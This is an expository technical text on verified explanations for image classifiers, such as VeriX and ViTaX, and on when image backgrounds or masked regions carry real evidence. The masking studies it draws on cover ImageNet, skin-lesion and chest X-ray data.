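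The whole image is always sufficient, so only small sets are informative. A sufficient set is minimal if freeing another pixel would break the guarantee. If the network is uniformly robust at $x$ with radius $\epsilon$, every pixel can be free at once, so the minimal set is empty. Learning anything about which pixels matter then requires a larger $\epsilon$.

### The VeriX algorithm

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, describe a program that finds a minimal sufficient set by visiting each pixel once:

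1. Put the pixels in some order, and start with none of them free.
2. Take the next pixel. Ask a verifier whether the answer can change when this pixel and all the pixels already freed vary by up to $\epsilon$, while every other pixel stays fixed.
3. If the verifier proves that the answer cannot change, free the pixel.
4. Otherwise, keep the pixel in the sufficient set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no pixels are left.

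In the paper's nine-pixel example, the program checks the pixels in order, freeing 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 and keeping 4, 5 and 8. When it reaches pixel 6, it tests it together with 1, 2 and 3, which are already free, because changes that are harmless separately may alter the decision in combination.

One pass is enough because the set of free pixels only grows. If freeing pixel 4 together with pixels 1 to 3 can change the answer, it can still do so when more pixels are free, so the program never has to test pixel 4 again. When the verifier finds that freeing a pixel can change the answer, it also supplies an altered image with a different answer, and the program keeps the pixel. The program also keeps the pixel if the verifier runs out of time (the limit was 300 seconds per test). The guarantee still holds in that case, but the set of kept pixels may be larger than necessary.

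To keep fewer pixels, VeriX first measures how much the network's confidence changes when it alters each pixel alone, then checks the pixels in order, starting with those that affect confidence least. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon=0.05$, it kept 180.6 pixels on average using this order and 294.2 using a random order. On traffic signs, with $\epsilon=0.005$, it kept 357.0 and 383.5, respectively.

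Wu and colleagues compare these sets with those of Anchors, an earlier program that selects segments of an image and tests them by sampling. They kept each Anchors explanation fixed and replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images. Over 1,000 replacements per image, the classifier's answer never changed for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. They list VeriX at 100%, but its proofs cover only changes of up to 0.05 or 0.005 per pixel, much smaller than the replacements. The comparison therefore shows that sampling can miss failures, but not that the answer would stay the same if VeriX's sets were tested with the same replacements.

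### Blank pixels that the answer depends on

VeriX's sufficient sets for handwritten digits include blank background pixels as well as strokes, particularly for a fully connected network, in which every unit in the first layer receives every pixel. For an image of a 2, some of the white strokes at the bottom must stay, because without them the digit might be a 7. Certain pixels on the left and in the middle must also stay black, because strokes there could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. For an image of a 1, different groups of blank pixels rule out an 8, a 5 and a 2.

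In images of digits, the background is relevant because a person tells a 3 from an 8 partly by where ink is absent. A mask that allows unlimited changes outside the strokes would let an attacker draw a different digit.

But that explanation works best for large changes. At $\epsilon=0.05$, a black pixel can only become a very dark grey, and a person would still read the original digit. Blank pixels that VeriX keeps at that limit show that the network is sensitive to faint marks. The choice of $\epsilon$ also affects how many pixels VeriX keeps. For one image of a 0, lowering $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.05 freed many more pixels, and at 0.01 all of them were free.

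The patterns differed for other networks and images. For a convolutional network, which first processes small neighbourhoods of pixels, the sufficient sets for traffic signs mostly left out the scenery around the sign. For signs with irregular dark shapes on white, such as "road work", the set included the white area within the sign.

### How the order changes the answer

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1. It assigns class A if $x+y$ is at least 1, and the input is $(1,\,1)$. If VeriX visits $x$ first, it frees $x$, because the sum never falls below 1 while $y$ stays at 1. It then tests $y$ with $x$ already free. The verifier finds $(0,\,0)$, where the class changes, so VeriX keeps $y$. If VeriX visits $y$ first, it frees $y$ and keeps $x$.

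Both results are correct. One proves that $x$ can vary and the other that $y$ can, but varying both at once can change the decision. Irrelevance to a decision is therefore a property of sets of pixels, as relevance to the label was for duplicated evidence. Combining the free pixels from two runs of the program may produce a region that does affect the answer.

The four-feature classifier from earlier shows how much the result can depend on the order in which features are freed. Its score is $2a+b+0.5c-0.5d$, the input is $(0.6,\,0.4,\,0.2,\,0.1)$, and the class stays the same while the score is positive. Freeing a feature lets it take any value between 0 and 1. The score starts at 1.65, and freeing $a$ can lower it by 1.20, $b$ by 0.40, $c$ by 0.10 and $d$ by 0.45.

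| Order of visits | Worst score after each test | Sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| $d, c, b, a$ | 1.20, 1.10, 0.70, −0.50 | $\{a\}$ |
| $a, b, c, d$ | 0.45, 0.05, −0.05, −0.40 | $\{c, d\}$ |

In the second order, the program proves that $a$ and $b$ can take any values as long as $c$ and $d$ stay fixed, even though the correct answer depends only on $a$ and $b$. A third minimal set is $\{b, d\}$, so every feature belongs to some minimal set, but no feature belongs to all of them.

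If changing a pixel alone can alter the answer, every sufficient set must contain that pixel, regardless of the order. Otherwise, some minimal sufficient set leaves it out. Testing each pixel alone therefore finds the pixels that no order can free, although neither example has any.

Someone who already has a mask from the task can avoid the problem of order by freeing the whole masked region in one test. A proof then shows that the region as a whole cannot affect this decision within the stated limits, but it does not show that the mask is right. For the watermark network from the previous section, VeriX would free the horse and keep the watermark in a photograph where both are fully visible, whichever it visited first.

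### The cost of finding small sets

VeriX needs one test per pixel, or 784 for an image of a digit. Even one test by an exact verifier is an NP-complete problem if the network is built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

It does not promise the smallest sufficient set, only one from which no pixel can be removed. Finding the smallest means searching through combinations of pixels, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra pixel. One might hope that a weaker guarantee would be easier to obtain. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied sets that keep the answer the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the other inputs take random values. They call such a set $\delta$-relevant:

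$$P\big(\Phi(\mathbf{y})=\Phi(\mathbf{x})\;\big|\;\mathbf{y}_S=\mathbf{x}_S\big)\ge\delta.$$

Here $\Phi$ is a classifier whose input features are each 0 or 1, $\mathbf{x}$ is the actual input, $\mathbf{y}$ is a random input, and $S$ is the set of features held fixed.

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if the first two inputs are both 1 or the third is 0. At the input $(1,\,1,\,1)$, fixing the first two guarantees "yes". Fixing only the first gives "yes" with probability 0.75, so a tolerance for errors allows a smaller set. Fixing the first and third gives "yes" with probability only 0.5. Adding an input to a $\delta$-relevant set can therefore make it no longer $\delta$-relevant, whereas a set that guarantees the answer still does so after any addition. The argument that VeriX needs only one pass doesn't hold for $\delta$-relevant sets because of this difference.

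Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of a given size exists is complete for the class $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$ whenever $1/2 \le \delta < 1$. The problem is hard because a program must search through the possible sets and, for each one, count how many of the random inputs keep the answer. In practice, sampling can estimate the fraction that do well enough unless it is very close to $\delta$. They therefore also consider a version that ignores such close cases, but the search remains hard.

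Approximating the smallest set is also hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can always find a set whose size is within a factor $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ is any positive number. For $d=784$ and $\alpha=0.1$, that factor is about 400. Keeping every input is never worse than a factor of $d$, so the theorem rules out almost any useful guarantee on size. These are worst-case results for logical circuits, which can be rewritten as ReLU networks. The problem may be much easier for a particular trained network.

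Later papers address easier versions of the problem. In *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) look for sets from which no group of features can be removed, rather than the smallest set overall. For decision trees and some other simple classifiers, a program can find these sets with a manageable number of calls to a solver for NP problems. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) also restricts the kind of classifier, on the grounds that finding exact smallest sets is unrealistic for classifiers in general.

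For guaranteed sets, the size of network that a program can handle depends on how exact the verifier is. VeriX's average times with $\epsilon=0.03$ show the range:

| Network | Images | Verifier | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fully connected | Digits | Exact | 161 s |
| Convolutional | Digits | Exact | 4,957 s |
| Convolutional | Traffic signs | Exact | 12,935 s |
| 50,960 ReLUs | Digits | Approximate | 1,841 s |
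| 106,416 ReLUs | Traffic signs | Approximate | 8,770 s |

An approximate verifier never certifies a false claim, but it can fail to prove a true one, so the program keeps more pixels. On the small digit network with $\epsilon=0.05$, it kept 330.8 pixels instead of 180.6.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that optimal explanations can be computed only for networks with up to 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger models, it reports that existing programs can find sets with a guarantee, but these may not be optimal. It proposes a more modest goal, "verifier-optimal" explanations, which are optimal relative to what the chosen verifier can prove, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding them.

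### Guarding against one dangerous mistake

VeriX treats all wrong answers alike, although reading a stop sign as "60 km/h" is far more dangerous than reading it as "no passing". Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, present a program called ViTaX that concentrates on one alternative class chosen by the user. It works as follows:

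1. Rank the pixels by how strongly the score of the dangerous class responds to each one, using the gradient.
2. Let some number of the top-ranked pixels vary by up to $\epsilon$, and ask a verifier whether the original class always scores higher than the dangerous one.
3. If so, try a larger number. If not, try a smaller one.
4. Stop at the largest number for which the proof succeeds.

In an example with 16 pixels, the proof fails for the top 16 and the top 8, succeeds for the top 4, fails for the top 6 and succeeds for the top 5, so the result is the top 5 pixels. Halving the range is valid because allowing more pixels to vary can only add possible outputs. This search takes about 10 tests for a digit, compared with 784 for VeriX. On the same digit network, ViTaX took 11.89 seconds per image and VeriX took 699.91. On traffic signs, ViTaX took 47.23 seconds and VeriX took 1,536.34. With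 a different verifier, ViTaX also produced explanations for a digit network with 693,802 parameters in under 70 seconds.

ViTaX highlights the pixels that may change, whereas VeriX highlights those that must stay fixed. ViTaX's guarantee is also weaker in that it only rules out the stop sign being classified as "60 km/h". Another class could still score higher than "stop".

Wang and colleagues count a smaller highlighted set as better, and report 121.47 pixels for ViTaX on digits against 472.30 for VeriX. But in VeriX a smaller set means that the proof covers changes to more pixels, while in ViTaX it means that the proof covers changes to fewer. Using an approximate verifier even improved ViTaX's result on a smaller network, from 129.66 to 111.46 pixels, presumably because the verifier could prove less.

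Another of their tests shows that the highlighted pixels are not a sufficient set. They held these pixels fixed and replaced the others with parts of images from the dangerous class. On traffic signs, the network predicted a different class in 70% of trials, compared with 93% when VeriX's pixels were held fixed.

### Confident answers from pixels that mean nothing to people

A looser test of sufficiency works on much larger networks. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, call a set of pixels sufficient if the network remains confident when every other pixel is set to the average value over all images. To find such a set, their program repeatedly removes the pixel that lowers confidence least when removed. For large photographs, it uses gradients to choose many pixels to remove at a time.

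This tests only one replacement for the missing pixels, so it proves much less than a verifier does. In the example with $x+y$, replacing both inputs with an average of 0.5 still gives a sum of 1. No input needs to be kept under this test, even though setting both to 0 changes the class.

Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier gives a confident answer based on pixels that contain nothing a person would recognise as evidence. On CIFAR-10, networks were at least 99% confident on sets of pixels that averaged less than 5% of the image. The researchers then kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every test image. A ResNet-18 network classified 94.76% of these reduced images correctly, against 95.17% of the full images. Four people shown such reduced images classified 19.2% correctly, while people shown the originals get about 94% right. When the 5% was chosen at random,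 the network's accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing.

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.14% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the border. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were mostly in the sky. The network can evidently reach a confident answer without the object, but this does not prove that it ignores the object in the full photograph, where the object's pixels might also be sufficient. Different search methods also found different sets of sufficient pixels for the same network.

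To test whether these patterns belong to the data, Carter and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on only the selected 5% of each CIFAR-10 image. These networks scored 94.96% on test images reduced in the same way, and the paper concludes that the patterns are real statistical signals in the dataset. This may overstate the case, because the pixels were selected to support the prediction of a network that had seen the whole image. Their positions could therefore reveal the predicted class even if their colours did not. Random selection avoids this problem, and networks trained on a random 5% of pixels scored 51.27%, well above guessing but far below the result for selected pixels.

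Pixels that are sufficient for one network are usually not sufficient for another. A second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of the pixel sets selected for the first. Carter and colleagues also found similar sets for an adversarially trained network, so adversarial training did not prevent overinterpretation.

They also found that sufficient sets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold. This is surprising because networks are less confident on images they misclassify, so they should need more pixels to reach the threshold.

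### What robustness proofs rely on

A proof of uniform robustness can also depend on the wrong pixels, as it would for the classifier that separates birds from bears by the brightness of the sky. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) looked for this in trained networks in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*. A verifier calculates a range of possible values for each unit in the last layer before the scores, and they call each range a proof feature. Their program, ProFIt, discards as many proof features as it can while the proof still succeeds, and tries to keep those that can affect the verifier's result most.

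A robustness proof usually needs only a few proof features. For a standard digit network with $\epsilon=0.02$, the verifier proved robustness on 459 of 500 images, and five or fewer proof features were enough for 449 of those 459. Banerjee and colleagues then made a gradient map of the most important proof feature, showing how it responds to the range of change allowed at each pixel.

In a comparison of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways, the proofs for standard networks depended on parts of the object but also on many background pixels. The proofs for adversarially trained networks depended less on the background. Certified training, which lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, removed most of the background from the proofs but also some meaningful parts of the object. Combining adversarial and certified training kept more of the object while still removing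 much of the background.

Banerjee and colleagues made the comparison by looking at maps of representative images, and did not measure how much each proof depends on the background. The maps are gradients, so they have the same weaknesses as other gradient maps. Banerjee and colleagues also treat all background pixels as spurious, which is doubtful for digits, because a blank area can distinguish one digit from another.

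### From a saliency map to a guaranteed answer

A verifier can also test whether a saliency map is enough to determine the network's answer. Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Saliency Maps*, call a network saliency-robust if any input with a certain gradient map must receive a certain classification. They combine two verifiers, Marabou and CROWN, to prove or disprove this property. In tests on networks for a synthetic dataset and for MNIST, they found the plain gradient map surprisingly effective at certifying the answer.

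The property does not imply that the map highlights the features that matter. In the saturated example, the gradient is $(0,\,0.3)$ only when $a$ is above 0.5, and the score is then at least 1 whatever $b$ is. This map therefore guarantees the answer "yes", even though its only positive value is for $b$, which cannot affect the answer for any input with that map. For a linear score, the map guarantees nothing, because inputs of every class have the same gradient.

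## When a region called irrelevant carries information

A verifier can prove that a network ignores an image's background, but this is desirable only if the background has no bearing on the correct answer. The background matters in images of handwritten digits, because blank pixels help distinguish one digit from another. In photographs and medical images, the area outside the object can also contain evidence that a classifier needs.

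### What the surroundings add

The background helps most when the object is small, partly hidden or easy to confuse with something else. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives the example of a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly out of sight. Its surroundings are a clue because this species eats mostly plants. But the background can also mislead. Another photograph in the paper shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, and a classifier that relies on the snow would call it a snow leopard.

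They cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, who used boxes around the labelled objects to split part of ImageNet into objects and backgrounds, and trained a separate classifier on each. The background classifier was right on nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong, which are the cases where extra evidence is most useful. Some of that accuracy may come from the boxes themselves, since the hole left by a removed object can reveal its size and shape.

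Fungi offer more direct evidence, because many species grow only in certain conditions. Janouskova and colleagues trained a network on photographs cropped to a box around the fungus. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was 44.96%, compared with 47.57% for a network given whole photographs, though poor crops could explain part of the difference. In a separate experiment, they also gave the crop network a written record of the habitat, and its accuracy rose from 44.00% to 48.22%. The record contains no pixels, so this gain cannot be a camera artifact. The record helped the whole-image network almost as much (from 43.50% to 47.26%), so that network had probably extracted little of the same information from the background.

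### When using the background pays

Whether a classifier should use such evidence depends on where it will run. Suppose that in a two-class task, the object identifies the class in 80% of images. In the other 20%, the object is too unclear to help, but the background indicates the right class 80% of the time. A classifier that ignores the background has to guess on the unclear images and gets half of them right.

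| Classifier | Right when the object is clear | Right when the object is unclear | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the background | 80% of all images | 10% | 90% |
| Uses the background, usual association | 80% | 16% | 96% |
| Uses the background, association reversed | 80% | 4% | 84% |

In the last row, the classifier runs in a different place, where the background points to the right class only 20% of the time. If the background is right in a fraction $q$ of the unclear images, using it gives an accuracy of $0.8+0.2q$, which beats ignoring it whenever $q$ is above 0.5. If a share $r$ of the images comes from the place with the reversed association, average accuracy is $96-12r$ per cent, which falls below 90% only when more than half of the images come from there.

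Whether using the background helps depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, a guess is right 10% of the time, so a classifier that ignores the background is 82% accurate. Using the background raises accuracy to 84%, even if predictions based on it are right only 20% of the time.

But average accuracy may not be what matters. Even under the usual association, 4% of all images have an unclear object and a misleading background. The classifier that uses the background gets all of these wrong, while the one that ignores it gets half of them right.

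The example also assumes that the classifier never lets the background override a clear object. Suppose instead that the classifier uses only the background, which indicates the correct class in 80% of all images. Its accuracy is 80% under the usual association and 20% if the association reverses. Most of the danger therefore comes from using the background when the object is clear. A classifier that could tell when the object is unclear would avoid that danger by using the background only in those cases.

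### Combining the object with the whole image

Janouskova and colleagues try to build such a classifier by making two predictions, one from the object and one from the whole image, and choosing between them. Their method, RCOR, works as follows:

1. A detector called OWLv2 draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, without knowing the categories. Each box $k$ gets a score $w_k$ for how much its content looks like a complete object. The method keeps the highest-scoring box and any others that score above 0.2.
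2. A classifier names the content of each box with some confidence $p_k$. The method chooses the box with the largest product $w_kp_k$, written $\hat{k}$ below.
3. A classifier also names the whole image, with confidence $p_F$.
4. The final answer comes from the chosen box if

$$w_{\hat{k}}\,p_{\hat{k}}>w_1\,p_F,$$

and from the whole image otherwise. Here $w_1$ is the highest object score of any box.

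If the chosen box also has the highest object score, the weights cancel and the more confident prediction is used. In one of the paper's illustrations, the classifier predicts "apple" from the crop with 99% confidence and "tennis ball" from the whole picture with 89%, so the answer is "apple". In another, it predicts "plug" from the crop with 46% confidence and "car" from the whole picture with 80%, and the correct answer is "car". The crops are rectangles, so they still contain some background.

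Janouskova and colleagues tested the method with two existing models. ConvNeXt is a network trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2 is a vision-language model that compares a picture with a short text for each category and picks the best match. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, without further training on crops.

| Test images | ConvNeXt: whole | object | combined | SigLIP2: whole | object | combined |
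|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 82.35 | 82.23 | 83.38 | 82.12 | 77.15 | 82.41 |
| Hard ImageNet (objects closely tied to their surroundings) | 81.33 | 76.40 | 81.33 | 74.40 | 57.33 | 73.07 |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.26 | 89.15 | 89.96 | 91.95 | 90.96 | 92.58 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.62 | 77.64 | 77.69 | 82.42 | 83.02 | 84.31 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them) | 10.36 | 29.99 | 25.64 | 60.93 | 64.63 | 65.87 |
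| ObjectNet (everyday objects in varied settings and poses) | 25.70 | 39.25 | 37.86 | 60.68 | 59.44 | 64.00 |

Cropping to the object hurt SigLIP2 on ordinary photographs but greatly helped ConvNeXt on unusual ones. The combined prediction was at least as good as the whole-image prediction in every comparison except Hard ImageNet with SigLIP2. Janouskova and colleagues attribute that exception to the detector, which often missed the labelled object. When they gave the detector the category to look for, the combined prediction outperformed the whole-image prediction there too.

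Removing a misleading background explains only part of the improvement on unusual images. Cropping each picture to its centre raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet from 25.70% to 37.53%, almost as high as with the detector's crops. Much of that gain probably comes from making the object larger. On ImageNet-A, centre crops reached only 13.77%, so finding the object mattered more. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that combining two predictions tends to improve accuracy in itself, which may account for part of the small gains on ordinary photographs.

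ConvNeXt was still less accurate on rare backgrounds than on common ones when it was given only crops. The gap was 11.51 points, compared with 15.64 points for whole images. The background left in the boxes could explain some of the remaining gap, or the photographs with rare backgrounds may be harder for other reasons.

The rule relies on confidence, and a network that has learned a shortcut can be confident and wrong. Spawrious is a set of artificial pictures in which each dog breed appears with one type of background during training and another during the test. A ConvNeXt network trained on whole images scored 37.91%, and one trained on crops scored 94.31%. Combining them gave 82.95%, because the background still determined the answer in some pictures. On Waterbirds, a similar but more widely used test, the combination did almost as well as the crop network alone. Worst-group accuracy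 (accuracy on the group of images where the classifier does worst) was 88.5% for whole images, 92.1% for crops and 91.4% for the combination.

### Supportive and spurious background

RCOR chooses between the classifiers' answers without changing the classifiers. Some recent versions of adversarial training instead change how much the classifier depends on the background. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a version that uses inverse adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make the network more confident in the correct answer. Training pulls the network's scores on attacked images towards its scores on these easier ones. Luo and colleagues found that the alterations often raise confidence through the background, and that Grad-CAM maps shift away from the object.

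Luo and colleagues' earlier method, DHAT, computed the network's scores for the background alone and subtracted them in full. In the new paper, they argue that this over-corrects. To measure the effect, they removed the backgrounds from 50 photographs in each ImageNet category, using outlines from a segmentation model, and recorded how accuracy changed. Accuracy fell in many categories but barely changed or improved in others. They call the background supportive for the categories where accuracy fell and spurious for the rest. Cut-out objects differ from the images a network is usually trained on, which could lower accuracy by itself, but that does not explain why accuracy improved in some categories.

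The new method, HICAT, subtracts a share of the background scores that depends on the image. If $\check{z}$ is the list of scores for the inverse adversarial example and $\check{z}_B$ the list for its background alone, the training target is

$$\check{z}^*=\check{z}-w(x)\,\check{z}_B,\qquad 0\le w(x)\le 1.$$

DHAT corresponds to setting the weight $w(x)$ to 1 for every image, while HICAT uses a small network to predict the weight from the image. For a snowplow, whose surroundings are good evidence of its category, confidence in the correct category was 70.4% with DHAT and 90.4% with HICAT.

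On CIFAR-10, HICAT raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.95% to 85.92% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.10% to 54.56%. On ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 65.90% to 67.12%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.70% to 42.85%. Subtracting less by using a fixed weight of one half gave 52.99% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as DHAT. One weight per category gave 53.73%, compared with 54.56% for HICAT's separate weight for each image.

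These results support treating the background differently from image to image, but they do not show that HICAT can tell helpful background from misleading background. Before training, HICAT scores each image by comparing the confidence in the correct category given the whole image with the confidence given the background alone. The score is close to $+1$ if the whole image gives the higher confidence, in which case the background counts as supportive or neutral, and close to $-1$ if the background alone does.

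Suppose confidence is 0.90 for the whole image, 0.10 for the background alone and 0.95 for the object alone. The score is about $+1$, even though adding the background slightly reduced confidence. A test of whether the background helps has to compare the whole image with the object alone, as Luo and colleagues did for the ImageNet categories.

### Hidden lesions

People can usually explain why the background helps a network classify an everyday photograph. This is harder with medical images because the network might be detecting a sign of disease that doctors do not know about, or a trace of the equipment. Experiments that hide the part of the image a doctor would examine show how difficult it is to tell which of the two the network is detecting.

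Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained networks to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, while hiding more and more of the lesion:

1. They blackened the lesion but left its outline visible.
2. They covered the lesion and its outline with a black box.
3. They enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, out of 299 by 299, so that it usually hid the lesion's size as well.

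For each step, they trained and tested new networks on images with the same parts hidden. The images came from the ISIC Archive and from the Atlas, a teaching collection for dermatologists. A follow-up paper, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), repeated the steps after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The table gives the AUC of networks trained on ISIC images. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

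| What the network sees | Real skin, tested on ISIC | Real skin, tested on Atlas | Average background, tested on ISIC | Average background, tested on Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion visible | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| Lesion blackened | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Large box | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 | 0.641 |

The networks still scored 0.711 when only the edges of the picture were visible. Bissoto and colleagues (2019) note that this exceeds the 0.67 dermatologists scored in an earlier study with the lesions in full view. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images. As a check, Bissoto and colleagues trained a network on completely black images, and it scored 0.5.

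The average-background results suggest that part of the 0.711 came from the box. With the same average image around the large box, only the box's position and, for the largest lesions, its size should vary, yet the networks still scored 0.598. They scored 0.670 with the smaller box, which shows how large the lesion is. The check with black images could not reveal the box's contribution because it removed the box too. The rest of the 0.711 must come from the visible skin or from something the camera recorded with it.

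### Hidden lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They hid the lungs, either along their outline or with a box around them, and trained networks to recognise five conditions. Even with the box, which removes much of the image, the AUC was at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.60 for the same two conditions. Age and sex alone would therefore not explain the networks' results, though the edges of an X-ray may well reveal both.

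Networks trained on full X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs, for all five conditions. Their AUC on the lungs alone was close to or below 0.5 for three conditions. It improved when the images showed everything inside a box around the lungs, so the networks probably used features next to the lungs.

A radiology resident with five years of experience then looked at a sample of the images. When the lungs were hidden, the resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. Both were in images where the mask followed the outline of the lungs, and one was an enlarged heart, which was still in view.

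The result was different for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on eye photographs with the disc hidden. The AUC was 0.58, or 0.44 when a box was used to hide the disc, so these networks learned little from the rest of the image. They mention an earlier study by Hemelings and colleagues that got good results without the disc. The region around the disc may therefore look irrelevant in one collection of photographs and informative in another.

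### Leaked shortcut or clinical sign?

Bissoto and colleagues (2019) think their networks exploited biases in the collections. They consider a real diagnostic sign around the large box unlikely, because none of the standard rules for diagnosing melanoma uses anything that remains visible there. In the follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of the bias by marking seven artefacts by hand: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches on the skin. Each correlated only modestly with malignancy. The researchers suggest that the networks combined many weak clues or, more probably, detected differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see.

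Some regions called irrelevant more clearly contain real signs of disease than others. A mask that follows the lungs leaves the heart in view, where a doctor would look for enlargement. Fluid around the lungs can also extend beyond the mask. The 2020 skin study says that the skin around a lesion may contain legitimate diagnostic information, although it treats bias as the greater concern. A pacemaker is a less clear case. Sourget and colleagues found that it increased one network's score for an enlarged heart, and they call it a shortcut because it has no causal link to the condition. But patients with enlarged hearts may have pacemakers more often, so a pacemaker could be useful evidence in hospitals where they do.

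Several tests can help to distinguish a shortcut from a clinical sign, and each can mislead:

| Test | Expected for a shortcut | Expected for a clinical sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on images from another hospital with the same region hidden | The region stops predicting the disease | The region still predicts it | Hospitals can share a shortcut, and a real sign can look different on other equipment |
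| Ask a specialist to examine the region | The specialist finds no known sign | The specialist can name the sign and explain it | The sign may be new, or hard to see in a masked image |
| Photograph all patients with the same equipment and procedure | The region stops predicting the disease | The region still predicts it | Patients with and without the disease may still differ in age or sex |

In the skin study, the score with the large box was almost the same on Atlas images (0.715) as on ISIC images (0.711). Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the two collections share a bias, although such similar scores would ordinarily suggest a real sign of disease.

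The X-ray networks trained without the lungs did badly on images from the NIH, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63 across the five conditions. They may have relied on a shortcut that failed to transfer to the new source, but the unfamiliar content may also have lowered their scores, because Sourget and colleagues tested them on full NIH images. Networks trained on full X-rays did poorly too, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72. Masking the NIH images in the same way as the training images would have separated the two causes.

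The resident's results make a familiar sign outside the lungs less likely, but they cannot rule out an unfamiliar one. The networks had trained on thousands of masked images, while the resident had practised on ten. Neither the skin nor the X-ray experiments settle how much of the networks' success came from shortcuts.

### What a wrong mask costs

Suppose that a mask marks a region as irrelevant when it contains real evidence. Invariance to irrelevant features can then require the same answer for two images whose correct answers differ. Let $x_R$ be the part of the image outside the region. The highest accuracy that a classifier can reach while meeting this requirement everywhere is

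$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(y\mid x_R)\Big],$$

because it can do no better than give the most likely label based on the remaining pixels. In the two-class example, this ceiling is 90%, although the full image allows 96%.

A test that uses the same mask cannot reveal the mistake. If 30 of 100 patients with fluid around the lungs have their only visible sign in a region that the mask marks as irrelevant, a classifier that ignores the region detects 70 of the 100, and one that uses it detects all of them. The test replaces the region with the same region from healthy patients. The first classifier passes for every patient because its answers don't change, even though it misses 30 of them. The second classifier fails because it changes its answer for those 30 patients.

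A certified bound would not stop the first classifier from missing the same 30 patients. The proof that the classifier ignores the region would be correct, as were the proofs for altered digits in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments.

Ordinary accuracy falls, but people may misread the drop. Bissoto and colleagues (2020) note that removing bias usually lowers accuracy because the network loses an unfair advantage. Someone who believes the region contained only a shortcut will therefore expect this drop and may take it as a sign that the training worked.

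Marking an irrelevant region as relevant is also a mistake, since it lets the classifier use a shortcut there. But this mistake does not force the classifier to discard evidence, and testing on images from a place without the shortcut can reveal the problem.

### Checking a region before calling it irrelevant

The experiments above suggest a way to check a region before anyone trains or certifies a classifier to ignore it:

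1. Train a network on the region alone and compare it with guessing. Train another on the shape and position of the mask alone, and a simple model on basic facts such as age and sex. If the region does better than all of these, it contains something else that predicts the label.
2. Ask a domain expert why the region predicts the label. The expert should see the same masked images as the network and be told which features it seems to use.
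3. Test on data from another source, with the same parts hidden. Also compare a classifier that uses the region with one that does not. If the region still improves accuracy in several independent places, it is more likely to contain real evidence.
4. Set the mask separately for each class, or for each image if necessary.
5. Record the region as undecided if the results conflict or nobody can explain them.

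A region may predict the label only in combination with other pixels, like the coin flips in the exclusive-or example, so a poor result in step 1 does not prove that the region is irrelevant. The comparison in step 3 can detect such cases because it tests what the region adds to the rest of the image.

For step 2, existing annotations can offer a quick check on a mask. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines a region that covers the lungs, the heart and a margin around them, and compares it with findings that radiologists had marked on X-rays. On average, the region contained 99.0% of the marked area in one collection, 98.0% in another and 96.3% in the NIH images, where some of the radiologists' boxes extend over the chest wall. A mask that hides everything outside this region would remove little of what radiologists mark. The comparison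 cannot detect signs that radiologists do not know about, and the average can be high even if a few findings lie mostly outside the region.

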